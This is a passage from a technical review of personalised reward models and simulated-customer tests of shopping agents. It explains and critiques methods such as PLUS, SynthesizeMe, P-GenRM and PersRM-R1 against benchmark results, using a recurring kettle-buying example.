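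Sparse data can cause a worse failure, known as posterior collapse. When a few comparisons reveal little about a person, the easiest solution to reach in training is nearly the same vector for everyone and an R that does not use it, which makes the reward model generic.

Lee and colleagues' variational reward factorisation, introduced in 2026, combines an encoder with shared scores and personal weights. The encoder turns each comparison into an estimate of the user's taste and a variance, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. The system then averages the estimates, dividing each by its variance so that the more certain ones count more. Suppose one comparison puts Ben's concern about noise at 0.9 with a variance of 0.1, and another puts it at 0.1 with a variance of 0.4. The combined estimate is

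(0.9/0.1 + 0.1/0.4) / (1/0.1 + 1/0.4) = 9.25 / 12.5 = 0.74

and its variance is 1/12.5 = 0.08. By this formula, the variance falls with every extra comparison, even though these two contradict each other. More answers from an inconsistent customer could therefore make the system overconfident.

The system next measures how far the user's estimate lies from several shared taste profiles, each with its own score in φ. Closer profiles receive more weight, and the weights add up to 1. The system can thus use patterns from the whole population for someone who has made few comparisons.

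Training also makes predictions more cautious when the scores disagree. If μ is the weighted average of the gaps between two responses and s² is their variance around that average, the predicted probability is

σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8))

Suppose two profiles have equal weight, and the quiet kettle scores 3 points higher than the loud one under the first profile and 1 point lower under the second. The average gap is 1, which would normally mean a 73% chance that Ben prefers the quiet kettle. The variance is 4, so the formula reduces this to 65%. A shopping agent could use this probability to decide whether to buy or ask a question first. On PRISM, the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 percentage points with the generic model to 2.7 with this method.

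Variational reward factorisation again improved preference accuracy more for simulated users than for real ones. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which a model picks the option the person preferred. On the most diverse simulated population, variational reward factorisation scored 95.3%, compared with 90.4% for the generic model, 89.0% for LoRe and 87.7% for PReF. PReF did well for people in its training data but scored only 81.1% for new ones. On PRISM, which contains real people's choices, variational reward factorisation scored 61.8% and the generic model 60.1%, so most of the difficulty in predicting those choices remained.

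Once a language model has processed the comparisons, the encoder calculates a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, while methods that fit the weights by repeated adjustment take 83–114 milliseconds. Lee and colleagues estimate that this step would take less than ten minutes for a million customers, compared with more than 30 hours for PReF.

### Written summaries trained to predict choices

Customers can't easily check a list of weights or a hidden vector. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) replaces these with a few sentences of English. In its method, PLUS, one language model reads a user's past conversations or choices and writes a short summary z. A separate reward model reads z along with the request x and the response y, and computes the reward r(x, y | z).

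The question is how to train the summariser when nobody knows what a perfect summary would look like. PLUS judges a summary by how well it helps the reward model predict another of the user's choices:

summary reward = log σ(r(chosen | z) − r(rejected | z))

Suppose the summariser reads Ben's purchase history and writes "pays more for quiet appliances". Given this summary, the reward model scores the kettle he chose 3 points above the one he rejected, so the summariser's reward is log σ(3) = −0.05. If the summariser instead writes "likes clear product descriptions", the gap might be only 0.2, for a reward of −0.60. Reinforcement learning makes summaries like the first more likely. The reward model is then trained on the new summaries with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and training continues to alternate between the two models.

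*RLPF* (2024) had already rewarded summaries that helped a language model predict a user's next activity, but it kept the predicting model fixed. PLUS trains both the summariser and the reward model, which made a large difference. On one set of simulated users, preference accuracy was 69.9% when both were trained, 59.7% when only the reward model was and 42.2% when only the summariser was. With summaries by GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, accuracy was 59.3%.

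Nam and colleagues report gains of 11–77% in accuracy over a generic model. These are relative gains, not percentage points. The 11% is a rise from about 56% to 62% for simulated users who each cared about some combination of helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. The 77% comes from a toy dataset called Pets, in which half the users want to hear about cats and half about dogs. No generic model can do better than chance there, and variational preference learning and pasting past examples into the reward model's prompt both reached 100%. (PLUS scored 99.8% and the generic model 44% in the published results, so the relative gain was even larger than 77%.)

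In a more informative variation on Pets, Nam and colleagues trained the models on cats and dogs, then tested them on users who preferred rabbits or birds. PLUS remained 94% accurate, while the model with pasted examples fell to 73% and variational preference learning to 45%. A summariser that has learned to report which animal someone likes can do the same for a new animal, but a hidden vector for "cat person" has no obvious meaning when the choice is between a rabbit and a bird.

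The gains were much smaller with real people in PRISM. PLUS predicted 62.9% of choices in new conversations with people from its training data, compared with 59.8% for the generic model. For people outside the training data, PLUS did worse than the generic model, predicting 59.7% of choices compared with 62.9%. Nam and colleagues suggest that the dataset is too small for the variety of tastes in it. A shop that used such a model for first-time customers could do worse than with no personalisation.

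They also gave the summaries to GPT-4o and had it answer new users' questions. A reward model they had trained on people's ratings of what mattered to them in an assistant scored the personalised answers higher 72% of the time. But that model correctly predicted only about 62% of new users' choices, and no person rated the answers, so the 72% is weak evidence that people would have preferred the personalised ones.

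### What a trained summary leaves out

Summaries trained in this way contain whatever improves predictions, so they may not describe the person in a balanced way. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar system that drew on several sources of user data. In that system, rewards based on log-probabilities, like those in PLUS, were especially prone to reward hacking. The summaries concentrated on people's activities, which raised the predicted probabilities most, and included little from the other sources.

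Training the summariser and the reward model together also creates a risk that phrases in the summary will affect the score for reasons no reader could guess. PLUS discourages this by penalising the summariser for drifting from ordinary language. The summaries also helped GPT-4o, which had not trained with them, predict which of two answers a new user preferred, raising its accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%. The more capable GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% with or without the summaries.

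Some of the PRISM summaries are readable but uninformative. One describes a leaning towards "a balanced response between detail and brevity", which would fit almost anyone. A summary saying that Ben "wants a good kettle at a fair price" would have the same problem.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, produce a user description without training any model's weights. Their method has three steps:

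1. A language model looks at a person's past choices and guesses the reason for each. It discards the reasons that led it to predict the wrong choice, and after ten attempts keeps the set that best predicts other choices by the same person.
2. From these reasons, the model writes a persona, which is a short description of the user.
3. The model uses the persona to find a few past choices that work well as examples. The persona and the examples then go into the prompt of the model that judges new responses.

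The examples turned out to matter more than the description. Ryan and colleagues tested the method on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They kept questions that left room for personal taste and pairs on which language-model judges disagreed. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 as the judge, accuracy was as follows:

| What the judge knew about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
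|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected examples only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |

Personas did help a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model when it wrote them using instructions developed with the large model. But a generic reward model trained on thousands of choices from the same two sources reached 71.5% and 63.5%. Adding personas to it raised these figures by less than one percentage point, well within the margin of error. Learning what most users of a service like helped more than learning about each user from a few choices.

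### Writing a rubric before scoring

A persona describes someone in general, but the same person may want different things on different occasions. In *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the reward model writes a persona and a rubric for each new request before it scores the responses. For Ben's kettle, the rubric might give noise a weight of 50%, speed 30% and price 20%. If the quiet kettle scores 9, 6 and 4, its total is 7.1. A loud kettle that scores 3, 6 and 9 gets 5.1. If Ben asked for a kettle to take camping, the model could drop noise from the rubric and add how heavy the kettle is.

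The model learns to do this in three stages. It first imitates worked examples from another language model, which Zhang and colleagues filtered for quality. Next, it practises with GRPO on users' past choices, without seeing what they have said they want. Its reward is

α × (how well the reasoning covers the user's stated preferences) + β × (1 if the preferred response scores higher, otherwise 0)

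A separate language model judges the first part. The model being trained learns to infer from behaviour what people would have told it, so it can later serve customers who say nothing. The last stage uses harder pairs and rewards only correct predictions. The reward then no longer requires the rubric to describe the user accurately, so the rubric could drift towards criteria that predict well for other reasons.

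To reduce errors in these guesses, P-GenRM writes several rubrics for the same request and averages the scores. It also borrows from similar people, much as collaborative filtering does. It sorts users into groups by their written preferences, finds the new user's nearest neighbours in the closest group, and scores the response as it would for each of them:

final score = average over the user's own rubrics + average over similar users' rubrics

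The two averages count equally, however much data the user has supplied. If Ben's own rubrics give the quiet kettle 7 and the loud one 6, but his neighbours' give them 5 and 7, the loud kettle wins by 13 to 12. Equal weighting is sensible when Ben is new, but after fifty purchases his own record should probably outweigh his neighbours'. Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.31% over earlier methods on standard tests, and a further 3% from combining several rubrics with those of similar users.

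*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses even less information about each person, only one or a few samples of their writing. The model analyses the writer's style, then scores two responses from 1 to 10 by how well they match it. Li and colleagues built the training pairs themselves. The better response was another text by the same author, or one of the author's texts with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The worse response came from another author or from a language model, whose output was sometimes off-topic and sometimes an attempted imitation of the author. In reinforcement learning, the model receives +1 for scoring the better response higher, 0 for getting the order wrong and −1 for an answer in the wrong format.

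Li and colleagues report that PersRM-R1 beat other models of its size and matched much larger ones. The main test set covered only five authors, though none of them appeared in training. A larger limitation is that nobody chose between the responses. The model measures whether a text sounds like the author, which is useful for drafting emails in someone's name, but people don't always want to read what they would write. Someone who sends terse messages may want detailed product advice. A shopping agent trained the same way would be rewarded for buying things that resemble earlier purchases, whether or not the customer was happy with them.

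### Data, new users and correction

These designs place different demands on the customer and offer different ways to put a mistake right.

| Design | What it needs from a new user | What the user could read | How the user could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF and LoRe | About 4–50 comparisons | A few weights, if someone can name the qualities behind them | Make more comparisons |
| Variational preference learning and its factorised successor | A handful of comparisons | Nothing meaningful, or approximate weights | Make more comparisons |
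| PLUS | Two to four past choices, or ordinary conversations | A summary of under 100 words | Edit the summary |
| SynthesizeMe | Usually 5–15 comparisons | A persona and some past choices | Edit the persona or remove an example |
| P-GenRM | A limited number of past choices, plus similar users | A persona and a weighted rubric for each request | Change a criterion or its weight |
| PersRM-R1 | One or a few writing samples | The reasons for each score | Supply different samples |

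The numerical methods can be partly interpreted. Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the responses that scored highest and lowest on each of PReF's qualities and asked it to name the difference. It produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", which were close to the traits the researchers had assigned to their simulated users. A shop could show such labels beside sliders. However, the labels are guesses about what each number measures, and a quality learned from real shoppers might mix price, brand and colour in a way that no short label describes.

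Editing text is less certain to work, although it looks easier. If Ben deletes "pays more for quiet appliances" from a PLUS summary, the reward model has to respond sensibly to wording that was not in its training data. Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit their summaries but did not test this. Editing a rubric is more predictable if the model actually calculates its score from the stated weights. In the kettle rubric above, moving 40 points of weight from noise to price would raise the loud kettle's score to 7.5 and lower the quiet one's to 5.1.

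### Whether a machine-written summary avoids people's difficulties

A model that writes the description saves the customer time and doesn't need to ask for technical terms. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, Claude's descriptions also worked better than people's own. The results are less favourable to learned summaries on PRISM, where participants had rated from 0 to 100 how much they cared about eight qualities, including factuality and creativity. A reward model given these ratings predicted 62.6% of choices, almost the same as PLUS with its learned summaries. For new users, it predicted 62.3% with the ratings, compared with 59.7% for PLUS. Rating eight qualities is much easier than writing instructions, so a short questionnaire may be a better alternative to a learned summary than a blank text box is.

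Like the people Nisbett and Wilson studied, language models can explain a choice with a plausible theory instead of its real cause. In the first step of SynthesizeMe, the model has no information about the user, and Ryan and colleagues describe its reasoning as pure speculation. The method then tests the explanations on choices the model hasn't seen. It should therefore discard a wrong theory about a customer once the theory fails to predict what she buys. This works only if her record can separate the possible causes. If every quiet kettle she chose was also white, her record doesn't show which quality she wanted.

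The personas were somewhat related to what people said about themselves. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each statement strongly matched a persona. With the largest model, 56% of personas matched the right person's statement and 46–47% matched a random person's, so most of the matches came from descriptions general enough to fit many people.

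Descriptions of a customer's preferences are limited by language even when a machine writes them. In SynthesizeMe, examples of past choices worked better than personas, which suggests that the choices contain details that a short description loses, though a better description might have kept more of them. A reward model can avoid this problem by using both a summary that the customer can read and past choices that supply what the summary misses. This gives the customer less control than a summary alone, because editing the summary leaves the old choices in place.

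### From chat answers to purchases

Almost all of these results concern chatbot answers, which differ in qualities such as length, tone and detail. A φ trained to recognise formality would not help with choosing a kettle, so a shop would need to train its own. The shop would have an advantage over the researchers because PReF depends on several people judging the same pair. This is rare in chat data, where people ask different questions, but thousands of customers choose among the same kettles.

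A shop's records also rarely show which product the customer rejected. A similar gap had little effect on PLUS, whose accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.3% when it received the answers that simulated users had chosen but not the ones they had rejected. PReF and variational preference learning need both sides of each comparison, so a shop using either method would have to guess the rejected product, as Bayesian Personalised Ranking does.

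Chat comparisons share one weakness with purchase records, which is that neither shows how a customer wants an agent to go about the task.

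## Tests of personalised reward models against a generic model and against prompting

Most results so far come from the researchers who designed each method, and each team chose its own data, language model and competing methods. Personalised reward models do less well in studies that run several methods on the same data. These studies also compare them with two simpler options, a generic reward model trained on the same people's choices and a language model with the user's past choices in its prompt.

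### Artificial users made from reward models

To make such comparisons easier, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, built artificial users. They collected 10,402 open-ended requests, had eight strong language models answer each one, and scored every answer with ten existing reward models. Each artificial user has ten weights that add up to 1, and values an answer at

R(x, y) = w₁ · RM₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀ · RM₁₀(x, y)

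Suppose there were only two reward models. The first scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 4, and the second scores them at 5 and 1. A user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 values A at 2.3 and B at 3.7, so she prefers B. A user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 values them at 4.4 and 1.6, so he prefers A.

Zollo and colleagues draw the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how much users differ. When α is close to zero, each user's preferences nearly match those of one of the ten reward models, and when it is large, all users have almost equal weights, so their preferences converge. In a population of 1,000 users with a low α, a majority agreed on the best answer to only about half of the requests. When they instead prompted one reward model with 1,000 written personas, a majority agreed on close to 90% of the requests.

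PersonalLLM's artificial users can't care about a quality that all ten reward models miss. Each user also has fixed weights and always picks the answer with the higher total, whereas real people contradict themselves. The data also favour methods such as LoRe, which assume that taste is a weighted sum. When Zollo and colleagues put opinion-survey questions to the artificial users, the spread of answers resembled that of the US public more closely than the answers of several language models did. This is evidence of the population's variety, but it doesn't show that any one user resembles a person. Zollo and colleagues make no claim of realism and offer PersonalLLM as a testing ground for methods.

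### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, tested eight methods on three datasets. The first treats eight of the PersonalLLM reward models as users. The second, P-SOUPS, has six artificial users with opposed tastes in expertise, level of detail and style. The third contains choices between summaries of Reddit posts by the five human annotators who had made the most judgements. The table gives preference accuracy with the largest amount of training data.

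| Method | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made reward model, no further training | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Generic model trained on everyone's choices | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| The same, with the user's ID number as an input | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| A separate model for each person | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| Shared model with a learned vector for each person | 88% | 68% | 86% |
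| Variational preference learning | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| Similar past choices in a language model's prompt | 51% | 49% | 48% |

A separate model for each user was a strong baseline where tastes conflicted, and sharing what the model learned across users added two to six points. But sharing didn't always reduce the amount of training data needed. With 1,000 training comparisons on P-SOUPS, the shared model scored 55% and the separate models 74%. Shenfeld and colleagues had found the reverse when they compared PReF with single-user models. Users with opposite tastes may have had too little in common for the shared model to learn from at first.

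The gains were smaller among real people. On the Reddit summaries, the separate models did slightly worse than the generic one, and the shared model beat the generic one by four points. At least 30% of users disagreed with the majority on 27% of the Reddit pairs, compared with 98% of the P-SOUPS pairs, so there was less for personalisation to improve. A shop could measure how often its customers disagree in this way before it builds a personalised model.

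Average accuracy can hide poor predictions for people with unusual preferences, like Ben. The shared model had the best average in PersonalLLM, but it skewed its predictions for the most unusual user towards other users' preferences. This user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The generic model predicted the user's choices with 35% accuracy, the shared model with 57% and the user's own model with 71%.

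Group Preference Optimization performed best for new users. It trains a small network on many people's choices to predict a new person's choices from a few examples. With 30 comparisons from each new PersonalLLM user, it reached 83%, against 74% for the generic model and 85% for separate models trained on the users' full data. Reusing the reward model of the most similar existing user scored 73%, no better than the generic model.

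Dong and colleagues also warn that personalisation can cut performance on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%. They took a reward model that picked the safer of two answers 92% of the time and trained it further on each dataset. After training on P-SOUPS, the separate models averaged 82% and the generic model scored 70%. The generic model also scored lower than the separate models on the other two datasets, with 83% against 88% and 87% against 93%. The declines are probably due to further training on choices that have little to do with safety, and a shop that tuned one generic reward on its customers' purchases would run the same risk.

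### Predicting real people's choices

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, give the most sceptical assessment. They trained reward models on some people's choices, adapted the models to new people using a few comparisons from each, and tested them on the new people's remaining choices.

Some personalised methods beat the generic model on Reddit summaries. The generic model predicted 73.7% of choices, while PAL, which describes each person as a mixture of a few shared tastes, predicted 87.0% and LoRe predicted 82.6%. Variational preference learning and PReF did worse than the generic model, at 68.7% and 65.3%. Conditions were favourable for personalisation because each new person provided about 100 comparisons. Rezk and colleagues also describe the preferences in this dataset as binary and stylistic, so a method has little to learn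 about each person beyond which of two styles they prefer.

PRISM is harder. Its participants often discussed values and controversial subjects, and each new user supplied about 15 comparisons. The generic model scored 77.9% and beat every personalised method, but Rezk and colleagues tested only one choice from each of 139 people to save computation, which leaves a margin of error of about seven points. On all of the new users' test choices, the generic model scored 64.5% and still came first, but by less than two points.

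Two other studies compared trained models on the filtered version of PRISM that Ryan and colleagues had made.

| Test on PRISM | Generic model | Best personalised model |
|---|---|---|
| Rezk and colleagues, one choice per person | 77.9% | 74.3% (PReF) |
| Rezk and colleagues, all test choices | 64.5% | 62.7% (PReF) |
| Ryan and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter models | 64.3% | 63.1% (generic model plus personas) |
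| Zhang and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter models | 63.3% | 65.3% (P-GenRM) |

In Ryan and colleagues' test, variational preference learning, Group Preference Optimization and PAL scored only 54–58%. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the generic model could also train on the data that the filter had removed. P-GenRM, which writes a rubric for each request, is the exception to the pattern. Its lead grew to almost five points when it combined 16 of its own rubrics for each user with rubrics from eight similar people. With only the similar people's rubrics, accuracy dropped to 57.7%, so here too data from similar people was a poor substitute for a person's own record.

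Rezk and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, found no sign of LoRe's published lead over a generic model on PRISM. They report that LoRe's released code doesn't reproduce the result, and attribute this to a known problem in how the code prepared the data.

All the models may score low partly because people choose inconsistently. Suppose participants shown the same pair of answers twice would make the same choice 70% of the time. They would then pick the answer they prefer about 82% of the time (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70), so even a perfect model of their taste could not score above about 82%. Nobody can calculate the real ceiling for PRISM without repeated judgments, so it's unclear how much of people's taste a model that scores 65% is missing.

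### From ranking answers to writing them

A reward model that ranks finished answers well may still be a bad guide for a model that is writing one. Rezk and colleagues tested this with reward-guided decoding. At each step, the language model proposes several likely next words, and the system picks the word with the highest value of

log(probability of the word) + λ × (reward for the text so far with that word added)

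where λ sets how much the reward counts. Say an agent is about to recommend a kettle to Ben, and gives "cheap" a probability of 0.5 and "quiet" 0.2. Their logarithms are −0.69 and −1.61. If Ben's reward model gives "quiet" a reward of 1 and "cheap" 0, then with λ = 1 the totals are −0.69 for "cheap" and −0.61 for "quiet", and the agent writes "quiet". With λ = 0.5 it would write "cheap".

To measure how well the combination works, Rezk and colleagues add up these values for each of two complete answers, one the user preferred and one the user rejected. *Policy accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher total. On the Reddit summaries, LoRe's policy accuracy was 81%, compared with 62–65% for the language models without a reward, so steering can succeed. On PRISM, variational preference learning and the generic reward both had a policy accuracy of around 65%,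 although their preference accuracies differed by nearly ten points.

They then checked whether the reward models with higher preference accuracy also had higher policy accuracy, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of method pairs that the two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The values were 0.08–0.31 on the Reddit summaries and 0.17–0.29 on PRISM. At 0.08, the method with the higher preference accuracy in a pair also has the higher policy accuracy about 54% of the time. Each ranking contained only eight methods, so the exact values are uncertain, but a strong relationship would probably have shown up.

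Neither accuracy measure evaluates what the model writes. Rezk and colleagues therefore built Pref-LaMP, in which a model writes a title for a research paper from its abstract, and they compare that title with the one the author chose. Their main measure, ROUGE-1, counts shared words. If the real title is "Quiet Kettles for Small Kitchens" and the model writes "Designing Quiet Kettles", the titles share two words, out of three in the model's title and five in the real one. The usual version of ROUGE-1 combines these two fractions into a score of 50 out of 100.

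| Size of the model writing the title | No guidance | Generic reward | Best personalised reward | Author's similar past examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.1 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 48.9 |

The best personalised reward never beat the generic one by more than a negligible margin. Retrieved examples did not help the smallest model, but they were the best option for models with 3 billion parameters or more, and led by about three points at 7 billion. Preference accuracy again did not predict title quality. LoRe scored 66% and the generic reward 85%, yet they led to titles of the same quality.

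The reward models' own scores were much more favourable. When Rezk and colleagues used the generic reward model to score the titles it had steered, it rated the steered title above the unsteered one 99.9% of the time. For GenARM, an earlier method, the figure was 100% at most model sizes, yet at 1.5 billion parameters its steered titles were slightly further than the unsteered ones from the titles the papers' authors had written. Scoring a personalised agent with the reward that steered it is therefore a poor way to tell whether customers are happier.

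### How much weight the title test can bear

Paper titles are an imperfect test of an author's preferences. An author's previous titles and abstracts contain the technical terms of their field, and ROUGE-1 gives credit for each word a generated title shares with the real one. Some of the gain from examples may come from this shared vocabulary rather than from the author's preferences. A baseline that gave the model similar papers by other authors would have helped to separate the two effects, but Rezk and colleagues didn't include one. The rejected title in each training pair also came from a different paper on a similar topic, so a reward model could often pick the right title by checking which one fits the abstract, without learning anything about the author.

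The reward models were small too, with 0.5 billion parameters for PRISM and Pref-LaMP and 135 million for the Reddit summaries. LoRe normally starts from a reward model that already predicts preferences well, but here it had to start without one.

Most of these reward models were trained on complete answers, but steering word by word required them to score fragments. Rezk and colleagues acknowledge this problem, though they note that GenARM, which is trained to score individual words, did no better. They steered word by word because training a separate policy for every user would cost too much, and they consider generating several complete answers and picking one too slow. A shopping agent may have time to generate several complete baskets and compare them, which is closer to what reward models are trained to do. The results also do not show what would happen if a company trained one shared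 policy on a personalised reward.

### A benchmark that reports better predictions

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about accuracy scores. They used 2,830 personal questions, each with a list of points the asker wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. Human raters gave the first kind 4.8–4.9 out of 5 for covering the points and the second kind about 1.5. They also rated the second kind somewhat less helpful in general (4.3–4.6, against 4.9–5.0), so the pairs don't isolate personal taste perfectly.

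The best reward model picked the right answer 75.9% of the time without any information about the user. Much of what people ask for, such as practical advice, is what most people would want. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98–99% with the true list of points in its prompt. Adding the user's raw history to general reward models made them less accurate, probably because they had never trained on such input. Having another model first turn the history into a predicted list of points worked better.

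Ma and colleagues tested whether more accurate reward models lead to better answers. They used each of six generic reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and also as the reward for training that model. A larger model then judged the results against the users' lists. Ma and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings by accuracy and by answer quality using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training, compared with 0.03–0.14 for earlier personalised benchmarks.

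Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor, which overstates the evidence. With six models, a random order would give a correlation of 0.37 or more about one time in four. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on the benchmark led to the second-best answers in both tests. Training with two of the six reward models made the language model worse, perhaps because the researchers had removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

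The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ma and colleagues show that their benchmark predicts better than earlier ones, while Rezk and colleagues ask whether accuracy predicts well enough to choose a method, and the correlations are weak in both. The remaining difference may be because Ma and colleagues' reward models scored complete answers and the same lists defined both the benchmark and the final judgment. Their benchmark therefore had more in common with the final judgment than a preference between titles has with the wording of a new title. Their six models also received no information about users in these tests, so the result may help a developer choose a generic reward model but doesn't compare ways of personalising one.

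### Prompting instead of a personalised reward

For models with at least 3 billion parameters, Rezk and colleagues advise developers to put retrieved examples in the prompt instead of using the published personalised rewards. Prompting worked better with larger models in their tests, and today's leading models are far more capable than the ones they tested. Prompting also improves with more user history. In Ryan and colleagues' tests on Chatbot Arena, each extra past choice in the prompt raised a language-model judge's accuracy by about 0.8 points, and five were enough to beat a judge with no information about the user.

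The near-chance results for prompting in Dong and colleagues' table are weak evidence against it, since they come from Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. Zollo and colleagues give a better reason for caution. They put past answers in the prompt of a small chatbot, and answers the user had liked helped most. But answers the user had disliked also helped, even when the prompt wrongly presented them as favourites, because stronger models had written them. An improvement after adding a user's history therefore does not prove that the model has adapted to their taste.

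Defenders of personalised rewards reply that a model's attempts must still be scored during training. In the earlier 60–40 kettle market, the generic reward slightly favoured the cheap kettle. Suppose an agent reads about Ben's blender, then buys the quiet kettle in two of four attempts and the cheap one in the other two. Training on the generic reward would reinforce the two attempts that ignored the blender. Putting Ben's history in the agent's prompt doesn't fix this, because the reward would still wrongly score the cheap kettle higher.

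This reply is sound, but it doesn't show that anyone needs a specially trained reward model, because a language model can do the scoring if its prompt describes the user. *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (2026) uses this kind of scoring to train a model to answer personal questions. A general-purpose judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for every point that matters to the user, and the reward is the average, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. *PRISM* (2026), a training framework unrelated to the dataset of the same name, also uses a prompted judge to calculate a "persona reward". Both rewards are personalised because the score depends on the user, even though neither judge has learned a vector or a set of weights for any user.

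Developers therefore have to decide whether a trained scorer judges better than a prompted one. On the PRISM dataset, OpenAI's o3 scored 56.3% with a plain prompt and 63.9% with Zhang and colleagues' instructions to work out a persona and a rubric first. Their trained model scored 65.3%, 1.4 points more than o3, which is now several generations old. But the trained model has only 8 billion parameters, and cost matters when training requires a score for every attempt at every task. Li and colleagues' small model, trained to recognise an author's style, also came close to a general model ten times its size. A newer general model might well be more accurate than both and still be too expensive to run millions of times.

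A company that uses an existing agent without further training doesn't have to choose between prompting and a personalised reward. It can put the customer's history in the prompt, and add a reward only if using it to choose among several finished baskets improves on the agent's first attempt. Rezk and colleagues tested prompting and reward guidance as alternatives, so their results don't show whether a reward would help an agent that already has the history.

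## Tests of shopping agents with simulated customers

Comparing finished answers doesn't show how well a shopping agent searches, asks questions or decides when to buy. Testing these skills on real customers is slow and costs them money, so researchers usually have a language model play the customer.

Suppose researchers want to test a shopping agent with a simulated customer called Ben. They copy a few thousand products into a mock shop and write a hidden profile, such as "lives in a small flat, dislikes noisy appliances, will pay up to $60". One language model receives the profile and plays Ben, opening with "I need a kettle" and giving details only when the agent asks for them. The agent searches the shop, talks to the simulated Ben and buys a product. The researchers then score the purchase with a rule that compares the product's listed features with the profile, or have another language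 model judge the match.

Researchers can repeat a test with simulated customers thousands of times and use the same customer for every agent. They also specify what the customer wants, so they have a nearly perfect personalised reward, which no shop has for its real customers.

### Using preferences that are already on file

Some tests give the agent the customer's profile and check whether the agent uses it well. For *ShopSimulator*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a mock shop from products on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Their tests used about 24,000 products, with around 120 similar ones in each of the smallest categories. Annotators wrote requests that only one product fully satisfied. For the personalised tasks, they moved lasting preferences, such as sizes and favourite brands, from the request to a profile that a language model had drafted.

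In half of the task types, the agent also had to question a simulated shopper who was vague at first. A purchase counted as a success only if it met every requirement.

| Task | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full request | 41% | 30% | 25% |
| Shorter request and a profile | 36% | 32% | 29% |
| Vague shopper | 29% | 38% | 29% |
| Vague shopper and a profile | 24% | 25% | 30% |
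| Average | 33% | 32% | 29% |

GPT-5 had the best average of the 14 models, but it scored below the other two when it had to combine a conversation with a profile. Many purchases were near misses, and GPT-5 averaged 59% under WebShop's more forgiving formula. All 14 models date from 2025. Current models may score much higher, as Visa's 2026 test suggests, though its tasks were different.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort Claude Sonnet 4's failures on tasks with a shorter request and a profile. In 56% of the failed runs (about 38% of all runs), the agent had ignored part of the profile. In 36% (about 24% of all runs), it had read too much into the profile, much as if it had ruled out every kettle without a noise rating because Ben had returned one blender. In the remaining 9% or so, it had confused lasting tastes with what the customer wanted that day. Telling an agent to pay more attention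 to the profile might therefore just replace the first mistake with the second.

The three shares add up to about 100%, so GPT-5 traced practically every failure to the profile. It seems unlikely that the profile caused nearly all of them, since Claude Sonnet 4 failed slightly more often on full requests with no profile. The figures are better evidence of how common each of the three kinds of profile mistake is relative to the others than of how many failures the profiles caused.

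Training made a small model much better at using profiles. Wang and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate successful runs by GPT-4.1, which raised its success rate on the same kind of task from 17% to 31%. They then trained it with GRPO, using a reward that multiplies the scores for category, attributes, options and price, so a kettle that costs too much scores zero even if it fits in every other way. The success rate rose to 57%, compared with 36% for GPT-5. The share of runs in which the model ignored the profile fell from 42% after imitation to 8% after GRPO.

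Real shops seldom have a tidy profile of each customer, and the useful evidence may be a remark the customer made months ago. In *Shopping Companion*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can find such remarks. They chose products from Lazada, an online marketplace in South-East Asia, and had language models write conversations in which a customer mentions wanting some of a product's features. They then inserted these conversations into chat histories about recipes, the weather and birthday plans. The histories average about 106,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of a novel.

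Half of the tasks require a single product. The others require several products that together qualify for a voucher and stay within a budget. GPT-5 succeeded on 75% of the single products and 54% of the bundles, for an average of 64.5%. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on single products, at 78%, but succeeded on only 24% of the bundles.

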